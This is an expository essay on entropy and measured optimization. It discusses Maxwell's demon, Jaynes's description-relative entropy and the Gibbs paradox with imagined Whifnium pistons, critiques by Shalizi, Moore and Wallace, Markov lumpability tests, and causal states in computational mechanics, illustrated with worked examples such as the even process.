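where $I(S;R)$ is their *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The right-hand side is constant. If the entropy of S falls, then either the entropy of R must rise or the mutual information must fall. Daniel C divides R into an agent and its environment, and finds three routes by which an agent can optimize a subsystem.

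An agent can release waste heat into the environment, as builders constantly do. A joule released into a room at 300 kelvin adds about 3.5 × 10^20 bits to the room's entropy. Putting a shuffled deck into one particular order removes about 226 bits, so heat from the dealer's hands could offset that decrease many times over.

Alternatively, the agent can move the entropy into its own memory. Daniel C gives an example based on Maxwell's demon. A wall with a door divides a box of gas. The demon opens the door whenever a molecule approaches from the left and closes it whenever one approaches from the right, until all the gas is on the right. Each molecule was initially equally likely to be on either side, so the gas loses one bit of entropy per molecule.

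A molecule now on the right may have started there or come through the door. The gas looks the same in both cases, but reversibility requires the present state of the whole system to determine its past. The demon's memory must therefore contain a record of where each molecule began, and its entropy grows by at least as much as the gas's entropy falls. We measure optimization if we track only the gas, and the reverse if we track only the memory. Once a finite memory is full, the demon has to stop or clear it, and clearing it moves the entropy elsewhere. Daniel C treats the free space in the memory as the demon's capacity to optimize, and uses algorithmic entropy to define that capacity so that it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

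The remaining route uses mutual information that the agent already has. If the agent's memory matches the subsystem, the agent can erase the subsystem's copy without raising entropy anywhere. Daniel C notes that the demon first copies information about the gas and then uses the copy. In an original calculation, the registers make this exact, with R as the agent's memory. The agent copies S by flipping each bit of R whose counterpart in S is 1, and erases S by flipping each bit of S whose counterpart in R is 1. Repeating either step undoes it, so both are reversible.

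| Stage | Entropy of S | Entropy of R | Mutual information | Entropy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (R holds 00) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After copying S into R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After erasing S | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The registers end in the same state as after the exchange, with 00 in S and the original contents of S in R. An observer who starts measuring after the copying step sees the entropy of S fall by 2 bits while the memory's entropy stays the same. An observer who starts before that step sees the memory's entropy rise by 2 bits. So the division into routes depends on when the measurement starts as well as on where the boundary lies.

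In *The Simplest Exorcism of Maxwell's Demon*, Norton argues that Liouville's theorem is enough to rule out the demon, without the idea of information. Almost all of a gas's phase space consists of equilibrium states. For a mole of gas, Norton calculates that the fraction of molecules in the left half of the box lies within 4 × 10^-12 of one half in all but about two in a billion of its states. A demon that reliably drives the gas out of equilibrium and then returns to its own initial state would have to map nearly the whole phase space into that tiny remainder. Even for the mildest departure from equilibrium, this would reduce the phase-space volume by about 29 bits, which Liouville's theorem forbids.

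Norton considers the information-based tradition badly confused, partly because most of its arguments assume the second law that they are supposed to protect. The argument that the demon must keep a record does not make that assumption, because it starts from reversibility. Norton's other example is harder to describe in terms of memory, because it has no sensors and stores no data. It is a trapdoor with a light spring, proposed by the physicist Marian Smoluchowski, that seems to let molecules through in only one direction. It fails because a door light enough for one molecule to push open also flaps at random from its own thermal motion and lets molecules through both ways.

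Norton's proof requires the demon to return to its initial state. The philosopher David Albert drops this requirement and concludes that a demon could lower the gas's entropy if it ended in different macrostates on different occasions. Suppose one macrostate of volume V evolves into two, each with volume V/2. Boltzmann's entropy depends only on the volume of the occupied macrostate, so it falls by one bit. Coarse-grained entropy also includes the one bit of uncertainty about which of the two is occupied, so it doesn't change. Norton doubts that such a demon could work in practice, because reliably amplifying a microscopic difference into a macroscopic one may create more entropy than the demon removes.

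Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker also argue that a demon is possible. Norton attributes their conclusion partly to their use of coarse-grained volumes. The same motion can expand or shrink these volumes, depending on which microstates the cells include. In his own proof, Norton counts only the microstates on which the demon succeeds and the states that result.

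## Jaynes's argument that entropy belongs to a description

Norton objects that coarse-grained volumes depend on which microstates someone has grouped together. Jaynes accepted this dependence for entropy in general but thought it harmless, because an entropy that belongs to a chosen description can still be used to make predictions about heat and work that anyone can test.

### One crystal, many thermodynamic systems

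Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, considers a crystal of Rochelle salt, which becomes electrically polarized when deformed. If experimenters work with its temperature, pressure and volume, they can write its entropy as a function of temperature and pressure. If they work with its temperature, one component of its strain (how far it is deformed) and one component of its polarization, the entropy is a function of those three. Jaynes concluded that thermodynamics defines entropy only for a *thermodynamic system*, which is a physical system together with a list of macrovariables. The same crystal is therefore many thermodynamic systems, and its entropy has no meaning until someone chooses the list. He called this the "anthropomorphic" nature of entropy.

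The two laboratories divide the same microstates into different cells, and neither partition refines the other. Jaynes anticipated the objection that each laboratory uses only some of the crystal's properties, and that a "true" entropy would be a function of all of them. But the list of properties has no natural end. Jaynes argued in his 1992 paper on gas mixing that a physical system always has more macroscopic degrees of freedom than anyone observes or controls. A complete list would give the position and momentum of every atom, so each cell would hold a single microstate and every state of the crystal would have zero entropy.

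Part of the idea predates 1965. Grad (1961) wrote that the proper choice of entropy depends on a person's interests, the phenomena under study, the available precision and the method of description. He blamed much of the confusion in the subject on a belief, "possibly theological in origin", that there is only one entropy.

### Entropy as a measure of control

Jaynes uses Liouville's theorem to argue that entropy obeys the second law even though anyone may choose how to define it. If it didn't, an entropy defined this way would be of little use.

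Suppose an experimenter sets the macrovariables at the start of an experiment and repeats it many times. The microstate differs from run to run and ranges over a region of phase space with volume $W_0$. Jaynes notes that one can read $W_0$ as the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate, but he thinks it more pertinent that $W_0$ measures the experimenter's degree of control over it. The system then evolves without exchanging heat, and by Liouville's theorem the region keeps its volume while changing its shape. At the end the experimenter reads off new values of the macrovariables. Let $W'$ be the volume of all the microstates compatible with those values, including ones that this experiment could never produce. If the experiment gives the same final values every time, the evolved region must lie entirely inside the larger one, so

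$$W_0 \le W'.$$

The entropy, $k \ln W$ with $k$ as Boltzmann's constant, can't have fallen.

Jaynes cites a theorem of Claude Shannon's to show that the starting region doesn't need a sharp edge, even though a few improbable microstates lie far outside it. The theorem implies that, for a large system, the logarithm of the region's volume, divided by the number of particles, is the same whether the region holds 50% of the probability or 99%.

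The argument requires the system to start in complete thermal equilibrium, a condition Jaynes thought physicists had neglected. Erwin Hahn's spin-echo experiments of 1950 did not meet it. In them, a sample whose nuclear spins have no net magnetization reliably develops a large one a little later, because of what the experimenter did to the spins beforehand. Someone who records only the present magnetization sees order appear without any visible cause. For such systems, Jaynes wanted a theory whose probability distributions would include the past behaviour of the macrovariables as well as their present values.

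### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, returned to the subject with an old puzzle about mixing. A divider separates two gases at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes it. If the gases differ, their entropy rises as they mix. With $n$ moles in total and a fraction $f$ on one side, the rise is

$$\Delta S = -nR\,[f\ln f + (1-f)\ln(1-f)],$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin for each mole. If both sides hold the same gas, the entropy doesn't change. The formula doesn't mention how different the gases are, so the entropy of mixing stays the same as we imagine them growing more and more alike, and then drops suddenly to zero when they become identical.

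Jaynes explained the jump by what it takes to restore the original state, following what he took to be J. Willard Gibbs's own explanation from the 1870s. If the gases are identical, putting the divider back restores every property that anyone was observing, although many molecules have changed sides. If the gases are different, each kind must also be sent back to its own side, which takes work or some other change in the surroundings.

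He then imagined that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically except that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element, Whifnium, and A1 does not. Before anyone finds Whifnium, every measurement on argon agrees with a mixing entropy of zero. Afterwards, experimenters can prepare pure A1 and pure A2, and they assign a positive entropy to mixing them, even though every atom may follow the same path as before.

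For one mole of argon, half of it A1 and half A2, the formula gives $R\ln 2$, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. This is one bit for each molecule. To show that the new entropy has physical consequences, Jaynes puts a movable piston of Whifnium beside the divider. When the divider comes out, A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is equal on both sides. A1 can't pass, so it pushes the piston along as it expands into the whole container. If the piston moves slowly and a heat bath keeps the temperature at 300 kelvin, the work is

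$$W_1 = n_1RT\ln\frac{V}{V_1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 8.314\times 300\times\ln 2 \approx 0.86\ \text{kJ}.$$

The expansion of A2 still does no work. To extract work from it, Jaynes adds a piston made of a second element, Whafnium, which lets A1 through and stops A2. The two pistons move apart and leave the mixture between them.

| Pistons available | Mixing entropy assigned (J/K) | Work extracted (kJ) |
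|---|---|---|
| None, and nobody knows of the two kinds | 0 | 0 |
| Whifnium | 5.76 | 0.86 |
| Whifnium and Whafnium | 5.76 | 1.73 |

The last figure is the temperature times the mixing entropy, the most work that thermodynamics allows for this change of state. That much work would lift a 100-kilogram weight by about 1.8 metres.

Jaynes uses this to answer the objection that an entropy that depends on information is subjective and so can have nothing to do with experiment. He remarks that the number of fish you catch is an experimental fact, and that it depends on what you know about fish. An experimenter who does not use the pistons can also keep assigning zero entropy change, and will correctly predict every measurement made without them. Energy does not depend on the experimenter's information in this way. Jaynes counts it as a real property of the microstate, so both experimenters assign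 the argon the same energy.

### A trick on the ignorant observer

Anyone who has the two pistons can make the ignorant observer believe that the second law has failed. Suppose the observer watches the argon mix while the pistons deliver 1.73 kilojoules of work. The argon ends at its original temperature, pressure and internal energy, so for this observer its state has not changed. But 1.73 kilojoules of heat have left the bath and turned entirely into work. The bath's entropy has fallen by 5.76 joules per kelvin, and the observer finds no compensating increase anywhere.

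The informed observer finds that the argon's entropy rose by exactly as much as the bath's fell. The process is reversible, so slowly pushing the pistons back uses the extracted work, returns the heat to the bath and unmixes the argon.

The bound on hidden information from the previous section explains the size of the illusion. The ignorant observer's initial macrostate includes every way of distributing the argon atoms evenly, while the actual state has each kind on its own side. The macrostate therefore hides one bit per molecule, and the apparent fall in entropy is also one bit per molecule, the most that the bound allows.

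Jaynes also imagines a third person who knows that A2 is a mixture of two kinds, separable with another element. If these kinds are equal in amount and begin in separate halves of A2's compartment, the third person assigns a mixing entropy of 8.64 joules per kelvin and can extract 2.59 kilojoules of work. The second observer, though better informed than the first, would count this as a violation of the second law. The third person could be surprised in the same way by someone who knows of a further distinction, and so on without limit.

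Jaynes therefore restated the second law as the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower entropy by manipulating only the macrovariables that define the chosen macrostates. The restated law doesn't rule out a fall in entropy, or even imply that one is improbable. He thought that a trickster could violate any stronger version.

Jaynes claims a second law only for sets of macrovariables with experimentally reproducible relations among them, such as an equation of state. One can partition states by which heart is nearest the top of a deck, or by how many molecules have an odd serial number, but no such relation connects these variables to anything an engine could use.

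### Why Jaynes rejected coarse-graining

In 1965, however, Jaynes dismissed one use of coarse-graining as "artificial". Several physicists had used it to obtain an *H-theorem*, a proof that some function of a system's probability distribution moves in only one direction over time. Since fine-grained entropy is constant in a closed system, they divided phase space into small cells, averaged the probability within each cell and showed that the entropy of the averaged distribution tends to grow.

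Jaynes objected that the averaging alone produces this growth in entropy. The averaged and original distributions give the same predictions for pressure, temperature and every other observed quantity, and the experimental entropy depends only on those quantities. The difference between the two distributions' entropies therefore comes from the choice of cells. Halving the size of the cells would change that difference without changing the result of any measurement.

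Jaynes can consistently let experimenters choose their macrovariables while rejecting partitions of phase space whose cells have no connection with their instruments. Choosing macrovariables means choosing which quantities to measure and control, and the resulting entropy implies definite amounts of heat and work that experiments can test. Choosing a cell size for the sake of a proof has no such testable consequences.

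The same paper shows that the entropy given by Boltzmann's H function fails such a test. The function uses only the probability distribution of a single molecule, and Jaynes proves that it gives the entropy of a fluid with the same temperature and density but no forces between its molecules. It leaves out the potential energy and the effect of those forces on the pressure, so it predicts the wrong heat for any fluid that doesn't behave as an ideal gas. The error grows in proportion to the size of the system. Jaynes did not object to Boltzmann's other formula, $k \ln W$. Calorimeter measurements can thus show that a description is a poor one for a given purpose.

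McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, agrees with Jaynes on coarse-graining and finds his treatment clear, persuasive and largely forgotten, but changes his reasons. McGlynn argues that any cell size is arbitrary because classical mechanics has no natural smallest cell. In McGlynn's view, it is better to let a thermodynamic state represent every probability distribution that agrees with its macrovariables, including its average energy, and to compute the entropy from one of those distributions. The one used is the *canonical distribution*, which describes a system in equilibrium with surroundings at a fixed temperature and has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same average energy.

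Jaynes justified this choice mainly by what the experimenter doesn't know. McGlynn wants a reason that would satisfy a physics student, and finds it in the definition of thermodynamic entropy, which adds up the heat exchanged with reservoirs of known temperature along a reversible path. Contact with a reservoir also explains how a distribution can really spread out. Gibbs had compared the spreading to stirring two coloured liquids, but McGlynn replies that stirring only draws the colours into finer threads, and that true mixing needs diffusion. The reservoir plays the role of diffusion because it becomes correlated with the system, and describing the two separately discards the correlations.

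This is a more physical story, though it doesn't remove the choice, because discarding the correlations amounts to drawing a boundary around the system.

### The melting ice cube

Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, object that if entropy only quantifies an observer's lack of knowledge, then "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it", which is absurd. Increases in entropy drive many physical processes, which happen whether or not anyone is watching.

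This reply misses the point of the 1992 argument. Jaynes insists that the argon may diffuse in exactly the same way before and after experimenters discover Whifnium. The discovery changes the entropy they assign and, once they have built pistons, the work they can extract. Two people who describe an ice cube by its temperature and volume will agree on when it melts, however much either of them knows about its molecules.

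The objection is stronger against the idea that entropy explains the melting. If ice in a warm room melts because the melted state has higher entropy, the explanation seems to need a fact about the ice, and Jaynes offers a fact about a class of microstates that somebody picked out. His best defence is that the size of the class is a plain fact once the macrovariables are fixed, and that describing the change as melting already uses those macrovariables, since "ice" and "water" are names for large sets of microstates. Mechanics explains why one particular microstate follows another, without using entropy. This leaves open why some macrovariables allow such simple explanations while most don't.

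Shalizi and Moore don't think macrostates are purely objective either. They argue that if macrostates were, physics would dictate a single level of description, yet thermodynamics and hydrodynamics (which tracks local densities within a fluid) both describe the same fluids successfully. In their proposal, the observer chooses what to measure and the dynamics determine the rest of the partition.

### A Bayesian would see entropy fall

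Shalizi's *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* makes a more technical objection. It shows that entropy never rises on average if the dynamics are reversible, an observer updates probabilities by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising them on new evidence), and thermodynamic entropy equals the observer's uncertainty about the microstate.

In the proof, reversible dynamics leave the observer's uncertainty unchanged between observations. Each observation adds information or adds nothing, so on average it lowers the uncertainty or leaves it unchanged. Suppose an observer begins with eight equally likely microstates, or 3 bits of uncertainty. An instrument shows which half of them the system is in, leaving 2 bits. The dynamics then put two of the four remaining microstates in each half, so the next reading leaves 1 bit. With noisy instruments,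 an individual reading can increase the uncertainty, but the average still can't rise. Since real entropy doesn't fall when people observe a system, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false.

Jaynes's derivation of the second law avoids this result by recomputing entropy at each stage. He takes the highest-entropy distribution that matches the current macrovariables and ignores earlier measurements. Shalizi calls this incoherent. An observer who maximizes entropy subject to both the earlier and the later measurement gets an entropy no higher than either measurement alone would give, so the arrow of time still points backwards. Shalizi also sees no principled reason for Jaynes to ignore the past here when he was willing to use it in discussing spin echoes.

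The 1965 paper's remarks on control come close to giving a possible reason to include information in a description, which is that the experimenter can use it. An experimenter who remembers that a gas started in half of its box knows one bit per molecule more than its present macrovariables show, as in Loschmidt's reversal. But an ordinary piston responds only to pressure, so the experimenter can't use that memory to extract more work, and an entropy meant to predict the piston's work should leave it out. Hahn's radio pulses do bring the spins back into line, so the experimenter can use their history, and it belongs in the description of that experiment.

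This reply concedes much to Shalizi. It stops equating thermodynamic entropy with everything an observer knows, which is the assumption he thinks is easiest to drop. He would define entropy by the phase-space volume compatible with the current macroscopic state, as Jaynes's 1992 formula does. The reply also depends on a fact about the dynamics, that the history of a gas becomes too tangled for any available device to use. Shalizi points out that Jaynes's approach was supposed to make such facts unnecessary.

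There is a similar but smaller dispute over whether a single system has an entropy. Goldstein and colleagues say that it does, because Boltzmann's entropy assigns a number to every microstate in phase space. Jaynes denies that entropy can be a property of the microstate. Both are right about the formula, because the number it assigns to a microstate depends on the partition.

### Finer control and finer information

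Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, treats thermodynamics as a theory of which changes an external agent can bring about in a system, not of what the system does when left alone. He uses "coarse-graining" to mean a mathematical operation that removes some details of a system's state. Each coarse-graining defines what an agent can do if its operations don't depend on those details. The coarsest one replaces every state with the corresponding equilibrium state and yields ordinary thermodynamics. With no coarse-graining, every operation is reversible.

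By Wallace's definition, Jaynes's procedure is a coarse-graining, since it replaces a distribution with the canonical one of the same energy and discards all other information about it. Jaynes objected to coarse-grainings that don't correspond to anyone's abilities, and Wallace's definition excludes those.

Wallace concludes that an agent can beat the limits of ordinary thermodynamics only with both finer control of the system and finer information about its state. Someone today who was told which flask held A1 could do nothing with the knowledge, because they would lack the control to use it. Control without information is not enough either. If an agent slides a wall into the middle of a box that holds a single molecule, the molecule will push the wall outwards and do work, but the agent has to know which side the molecule is on before attaching a weight. At 300 kelvin, this one bit of information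 yields about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work.

The forum post *Entropy and Temperature* takes Jaynes's argument to its extreme, claiming that someone with perfect knowledge of a system can extract all its energy as work. It quotes Yudkowsky's example of a glass of hot water that is "cold in a genuinely thermodynamic sense" for someone who knows the state of every molecule. In the example, this person could draw electricity from the water and leave an ice cube. A thermometer would still give everyone the same reading, and under Wallace's condition the person would also need tools that act on individual molecules.

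Wallace separates two versions of the second law. The first, that entropy doesn't decrease, is relative to a coarse-graining, and finer control can violate it, which agrees with Jaynes. The second is that no cyclic process can have as its only effect turning heat into work or moving heat from a colder body to a hotter one. Wallace holds that this version applies to every agent the laws of physics allow, including one with complete microscopic control.

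The argon trick is consistent with this because it was not a cycle. Its work came from the heat of the bath, but the argon ended up mixed. Unmixing the argon to repeat the trick uses up the 1.73 kilojoules already gained. Jaynes's claim that a trickster can always fake a violation therefore holds for the entropy principle, but it holds for the cyclic version only while the ignorant observer overlooks a change in the argon.

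### Whether optimization has a counterpart to work

Much of this carries over to measured optimization. The two observers of the dealer's deck resemble the two observers of the argon, and for the entropy-drop measure the correspondence is exact. The ignorant observer of the argon measures an entropy drop of about 6 × 10²³ bits and would have to credit the pistons with that much optimization. The informed observer includes the rise in the argon's entropy and finds no optimization, like the observer of both registers in the swap.

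Jaynes's argument is hard to apply to optimization because it relies on a way to check the entropies. An experimenter who assigns 5.76 joules per kelvin to the mixing predicts that the best pistons will deliver 1.73 kilojoules, which can be checked by measuring how far they raise a weight. Someone who assigned 20 joules per kelvin would predict too much work. But if one person says that the dealer achieved 48.8 bits of optimization and another says 1 bit, it isn't obvious what different observations they should expect.

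Extractable work helps decide between weighting the cells by size and counting each cell once. A deck with its reds on top and each colour in random order has 48.8 bits less entropy than a shuffled one. In principle, an engine able to act on the order of cards could use that difference to extract about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of work at 300 kelvin. Counting each cell once gives a difference of only 1 bit, which could not yield that much work, so the result supports weighting by size. But a deck with its blacks on top would yield the same amount, and so would one drawn at random from the 26!² orders that the dealer likes least. The work depends on how far the entropy fell, and doesn't show whether anyone wanted the result, which the rank measure is meant to record.

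Full knowledge also gives the person with the glass of water usable energy in place of the lost uncertainty, provided that the tools to extract it exist. If optimization is a matter of surprise, as the reader who worried about an all-knowing observer assumed, full knowledge removes the bits of optimization without providing anything in return.

A combination lock is more like the Whifnium piston, because it responds to one distinction between states and ignores the others. A lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations, so opening it scores about 13.3 bits, and someone who dials at random will need 10,000 attempts on average. Anyone can count the attempts, whatever they believe about the lock. Yudkowsky's black box, which accepts or rejects the strings that a searcher submits, works in the same way. Whenever a device registers success, we can test a count of bits by counting the random trials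 needed to succeed.

For most goals, only a person can do what a lock does and determine whether the goal has been met. The owner of a room decides whether it is tidy, and an owner who tolerates books on the floor accepts more arrangements, like a lock that opens to more combinations. The analogy with thermodynamics fails when we compare these standards. In thermodynamics, a finer description matched by finer control never makes less work available, because an experimenter who discovers a new kind of piston can still choose not to use it. The argon observers can therefore be ranked by how much work they can extract, with the best-informed at the top. Locks can't be ranked in a corresponding way, since one that opens to a single combination is no more correct than one that opens to a hundred.

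## Partitions that predict their own future, and causal states

Temperature and pressure describe a gas better than the number of molecules with odd serial numbers does, plausibly because their present values are enough to forecast their later ones. A partition with this property is *Markovian*, meaning that once we know the system's present cell, knowing its past cells would not help us predict its future ones. Whether a partition is Markovian depends on the system's dynamics as well as on the choice of cells. The property might therefore give two observers who disagree about how much optimization took place a way to choose between their partitions without appealing to taste.

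### The lumpability test

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell used the weather in the Land of Oz as an example. After a sunny day in Oz, the chances are 1/2 for rain and 1/2 for snow. After a rainy day, they are 1/4 for sun, 1/2 for rain and 1/4 for snow. After a snowy day, they are 1/4 for sun, 1/4 for rain and 1/2 for snow.

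Merging states usually destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes. A chain is *lumpable* for a partition if the merged chain keeps the property. Kemeny and Snell introduced the idea in 1963, according to *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025), and found an exact test for it. For every pair of cells $C_i$ and $C_j$, the total probability of moving into $C_j$,

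$$\sum_{y \in C_j} P(x \to y),$$

must be the same for every microstate $x$ in $C_i$.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) applies the test to the weather in Oz. Rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" because each leads to sun with probability 1/4 and to more bad weather with probability 3/4. Merging sun and rain into "no snow" fails because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 but follows rain with probability 1/4.

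An observer who records only whether it snowed therefore needs to remember past days, because the chance of snow tomorrow can differ between two snowless days. On the first snowless day after snow, sun and rain are equally likely, and the chance of snow the next day is 37.5%. If the next day is also snowless, it is probably rainy, since sun never follows sun, and the chance of snow the day after that falls to 30%.

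The test can also rule out a macrovariable that seems natural. Atay and colleagues model 100 people who each hold one of two opinions. At every step, one person meets another and usually adopts that person's opinion, but occasionally takes the opposite one. The people form two communities of 50 and meet members of their own community more often. The total number of people who hold a given opinion isn't Markovian in this model. If all 50 supporters of an opinion live in one community, people who disagree rarely meet, so the total changes more slowly than it would with the supporters evenly spread. Counting the supporters in each community separately passes the test. This refinement has 51 × 51 = 2,601 cells, compared with 101 for the total and 2^100 microstates.

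The Kemeny–Snell test requires the property to hold for every starting distribution, which *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* calls strong lumpability. A chain is weakly lumpable if the property holds for at least one starting distribution. Suppose state a always leads to c, while b and c each lead to a or b with equal probability. The partition {a, b}, {c} fails the test, since a always moves to c and b never does. But if the system starts in a or b with equal probability, the two remain equally likely whenever it is in their cell. The chance of moving to c from that cell is then always 1/2, and knowing the earlier cells doesn't improve the forecast. If an observer knows that the system starts in a, the chance is 1 at the first step and 1/2 on later visits to the cell. Whether the merged chain has fixed transition probabilities can therefore depend on what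 someone knows about the start.

The same example shows that a Markovian partition can leave out information that would improve its forecasts. Someone who could tell a from b would know for certain whether c came next. Atay and colleagues prove that, in general, the microstate adds at least as much information about the next cell as the past cells do. So if the microstate adds nothing, the partition must be Markovian, but the microstate can still add a lot when the partition is Markovian.

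### Why passing the test is not enough

The test doesn't identify a unique partition. A partition that puts all the microstates in one cell always passes, because each microstate moves to that cell with probability 1. So does one that gives each microstate its own cell, because no cell then holds two microstates that could differ. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that one chain can have several valid partitions, and that trying every possible partition is impractical even for chains of moderate size. A chain with 20 states has about 52 trillion partitions.

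In a closed, reversible system with finitely many microstates, every partition that passes the test gives an entropy drop of exactly zero. The argument for this is original. Each microstate has one definite successor, so a cell can pass only if all its microstates move into the same cell. Distinct microstates stay distinct, so the receiving cell must be at least as large. The dynamics only rearrange the microstates, so every cell receives some, which means the cells only change places. If one cell moved into a larger one, another would have to move into a smaller one, which is impossible. Every cell therefore moves onto a cell of its own size, so the coarse-grained entropy stays the same.

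In the register exchange, the partitions that gave a nonzero entropy drop (by S, by R and by the first bit of S) all fail the test, because each register's next value is the other's current value. Partitions that record both registers, or only the positions where they differ, pass the test and give an entropy drop of zero.

The entropy of an expanding gas can rise because its present macrostate only approximately determines the next one. Nearly every microstate of a uniform gas leads to another uniform one, but a tiny fraction, including Loschmidt's reversed gas, lead back to half of the container. De Roeck, Maes and Netočný (2006), in an abstract that Shalizi reproduces in *Foundations and History of Statistical Mechanics* (2007), treat the ideal case, in which the present macrostate always determines the next one and the entropy can't fall. They add that this holds exactly only in the limit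 where the large and small scales are infinitely far apart.

Entropy on a partition that passes the test can therefore drop only if the system is open to its surroundings. A model can represent the surroundings' influence as random moves, as the remaining examples in this section do.

### Causal states

Since 1989, the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues have developed *computational mechanics*, a theory that starts from a sequence of observations and looks for the smallest memory that gives the best possible forecasts. The *history* is everything observed up to the present. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

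$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

A fair coin has only one causal state, because all histories give the same probabilities for future flips. A sequence that repeats 0001 forever has four causal states, one for each position in the cycle.

The *statistical complexity* of a process is the entropy of its causal states, or the average number of bits needed to store the current one. It is 0 bits for the coin and 2 bits for the repeating sequence. The coin is as random as a process with two outcomes can be, but remembering its past flips doesn't help predict future ones.

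Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved the main theorems. They assumed discrete observations, exactly known probabilities and a *stationary* process, one whose statistics don't change over time. For any way of grouping histories into cells, and for futures of any length,

$$H(\text{future} \mid \text{cell}) \ge H(\text{future} \mid \text{causal state}),$$

where each side is the average uncertainty about the future that remains after learning the cell or the causal state. Causal states forecast as well as the whole history, and no grouping can do better. They are also the coarsest grouping that forecasts this well, and they have the least statistical complexity. Any other grouping that matches them in both accuracy and complexity can differ only on histories that have zero probability.

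If a cell mixes histories from two causal states, its forecast is an average of two different distributions. The entropy of that average is higher than the average entropy of the two distributions, so mixing makes the forecast more uncertain. In a grouping that forecasts as well as possible, each cell must therefore lie within one causal state, so the cell determines the causal state. Since a variable determined by the cell can't have more entropy than the cell itself, the cells must have at least as much entropy as the causal states.

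The sequence of causal states is Markovian, meaning that given the present state, the next one does not depend on earlier ones. The present state gives the probabilities for the next observation, and together with that observation it determines the next state.

These guarantees apply to forecasts of every length. Predicting only the next symbol of the 0001 sequence allows the three positions that come before a 0 to be merged. This leaves two cells with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and reduces the memory from 2 bits to 0.81. But the merged grouping is no longer Markovian, because how soon the system leaves the larger cell depends on how long it has been there. The forecast length is therefore another choice that can affect the partition.

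### The even process

The even process is a standard example of a sequence whose current symbol predicts the future less well than its full history does. It produces 0s and 1s at random, except that 1s come only in runs of even length. We can model it with three microstates, "0", "first 1" and "second 1", named after the symbol each one shows. The first 1 of a pair always leads to the second. From 0 or a second 1, the process moves to 0 or a first 1 with equal probability. In the long run, each microstate has probability 1/3.

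An observer sees only the symbols. After 0, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability 3/4, since the observer can't tell whether the 1 is the first or second of its pair. This partition into symbols fails the lumpability test because 0 never follows the first 1 of a pair but follows the second half the time.

A better forecaster counts the 1s since the last 0. If the count is odd, the next symbol must be 1. If the count is even (including zero), the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. These are the two causal states. The even state has probability 2/3 and the odd state 1/3, which gives a statistical complexity of

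$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

The next symbol is uncertain only in the even state, where its uncertainty is 1 bit. The *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty for someone who knows the whole history, is therefore 2/3 of a bit per symbol.

| What the forecaster keeps | Passes the test | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about next symbol (bits) |
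|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 0 | 0.918 |
| Present symbol | No | 0.918 | 0.874 |
| Causal state | Yes | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| Exact microstate | Yes | 1.585 | 0.667 |

Remembering the present symbol takes as much memory as remembering the causal state, but it removes only a small part of the avoidable uncertainty. Remembering the exact microstate takes more memory than remembering the causal state and gives no better forecast.

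A longer window of past symbols doesn't fully solve the problem either. The last ten symbols are all 1s about 3% of the time, and the forecaster then can't tell whether the count is odd or even. Every finite window has this problem for some histories, though the causal state needs only two values.

Someone who starts watching in the middle of the sequence has the same difficulty until the first 0 appears, which takes 3.3 symbols on average. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls the stages before that point *transient* causal states, which a machine may pass through while it synchronizes but never returns to afterward. The even process has two, one for when the observer has seen an even number of 1s and one for an odd number. The chance that the next symbol is 0 is 1/3 in the even case and 1/4 in the odd case.

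### From observables to macrostates

Shalizi and Moore apply causal states to physics in a paper that circulated as a preprint from 2003 and appeared in *Foundations of Physics* in 2024 or 2025 (catalogues differ on the year). They start with what an observer can measure, which divides phase space into cells. A single reading y places the system in one cell. Two successive readings, x and then y, narrow the possibilities to the microstates in cell y that were in cell x one step earlier. Longer sequences divide phase space more finely.

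The next step is to merge histories that give the same forecast. The resulting causal states correspond to regions of phase space, and Shalizi and Moore suggest that in principle some measurement could detect them directly. If the causal states differ from the observed cells, the observer can add a variable that supplies the missing history, or remove a distinction that doesn't improve prediction. The observer stops when the present cell gives as good a forecast as the past does.

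Shalizi and Moore also describe the result as the coarsest Markovian refinement of the observed partition, but that refinement can differ from the causal states. In the even process, any Markovian refinement of the symbols must separate the first 1 from the second, so it has all three microstates as cells and an entropy of 1.585 bits. The causal states group 0 with the second 1, because both lead to the same future, and have an entropy of 0.918 bits. The choice between the two partitions depends on whether a macrostate has to include the present reading or only what the reading implies about the future. Shalizi and Moore later allow for causal states that are not refinements, so they seem to rely on the definition by prediction.

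If microstates follow one another at random, as Shalizi and Moore allow, causal states may not correspond to regions of phase space, because the same microstate can follow different histories. In the Land of Oz, a rainy day can be the first snowless day or the second, and an observer who records only snow will assign it to a different causal state in each case. The chances of snow after one, two, three and four snowless days are 37.5%, 30%, 32.1% and 31.6%. They approach 31.7% without ever repeating, so this observer needs infinitely many causal states to describe a chain with three microstates. This contradicts Shalizi and Moore's claim that the causal states of a coarser measurement cannot be finer than the states of a finer measurement that is causal.

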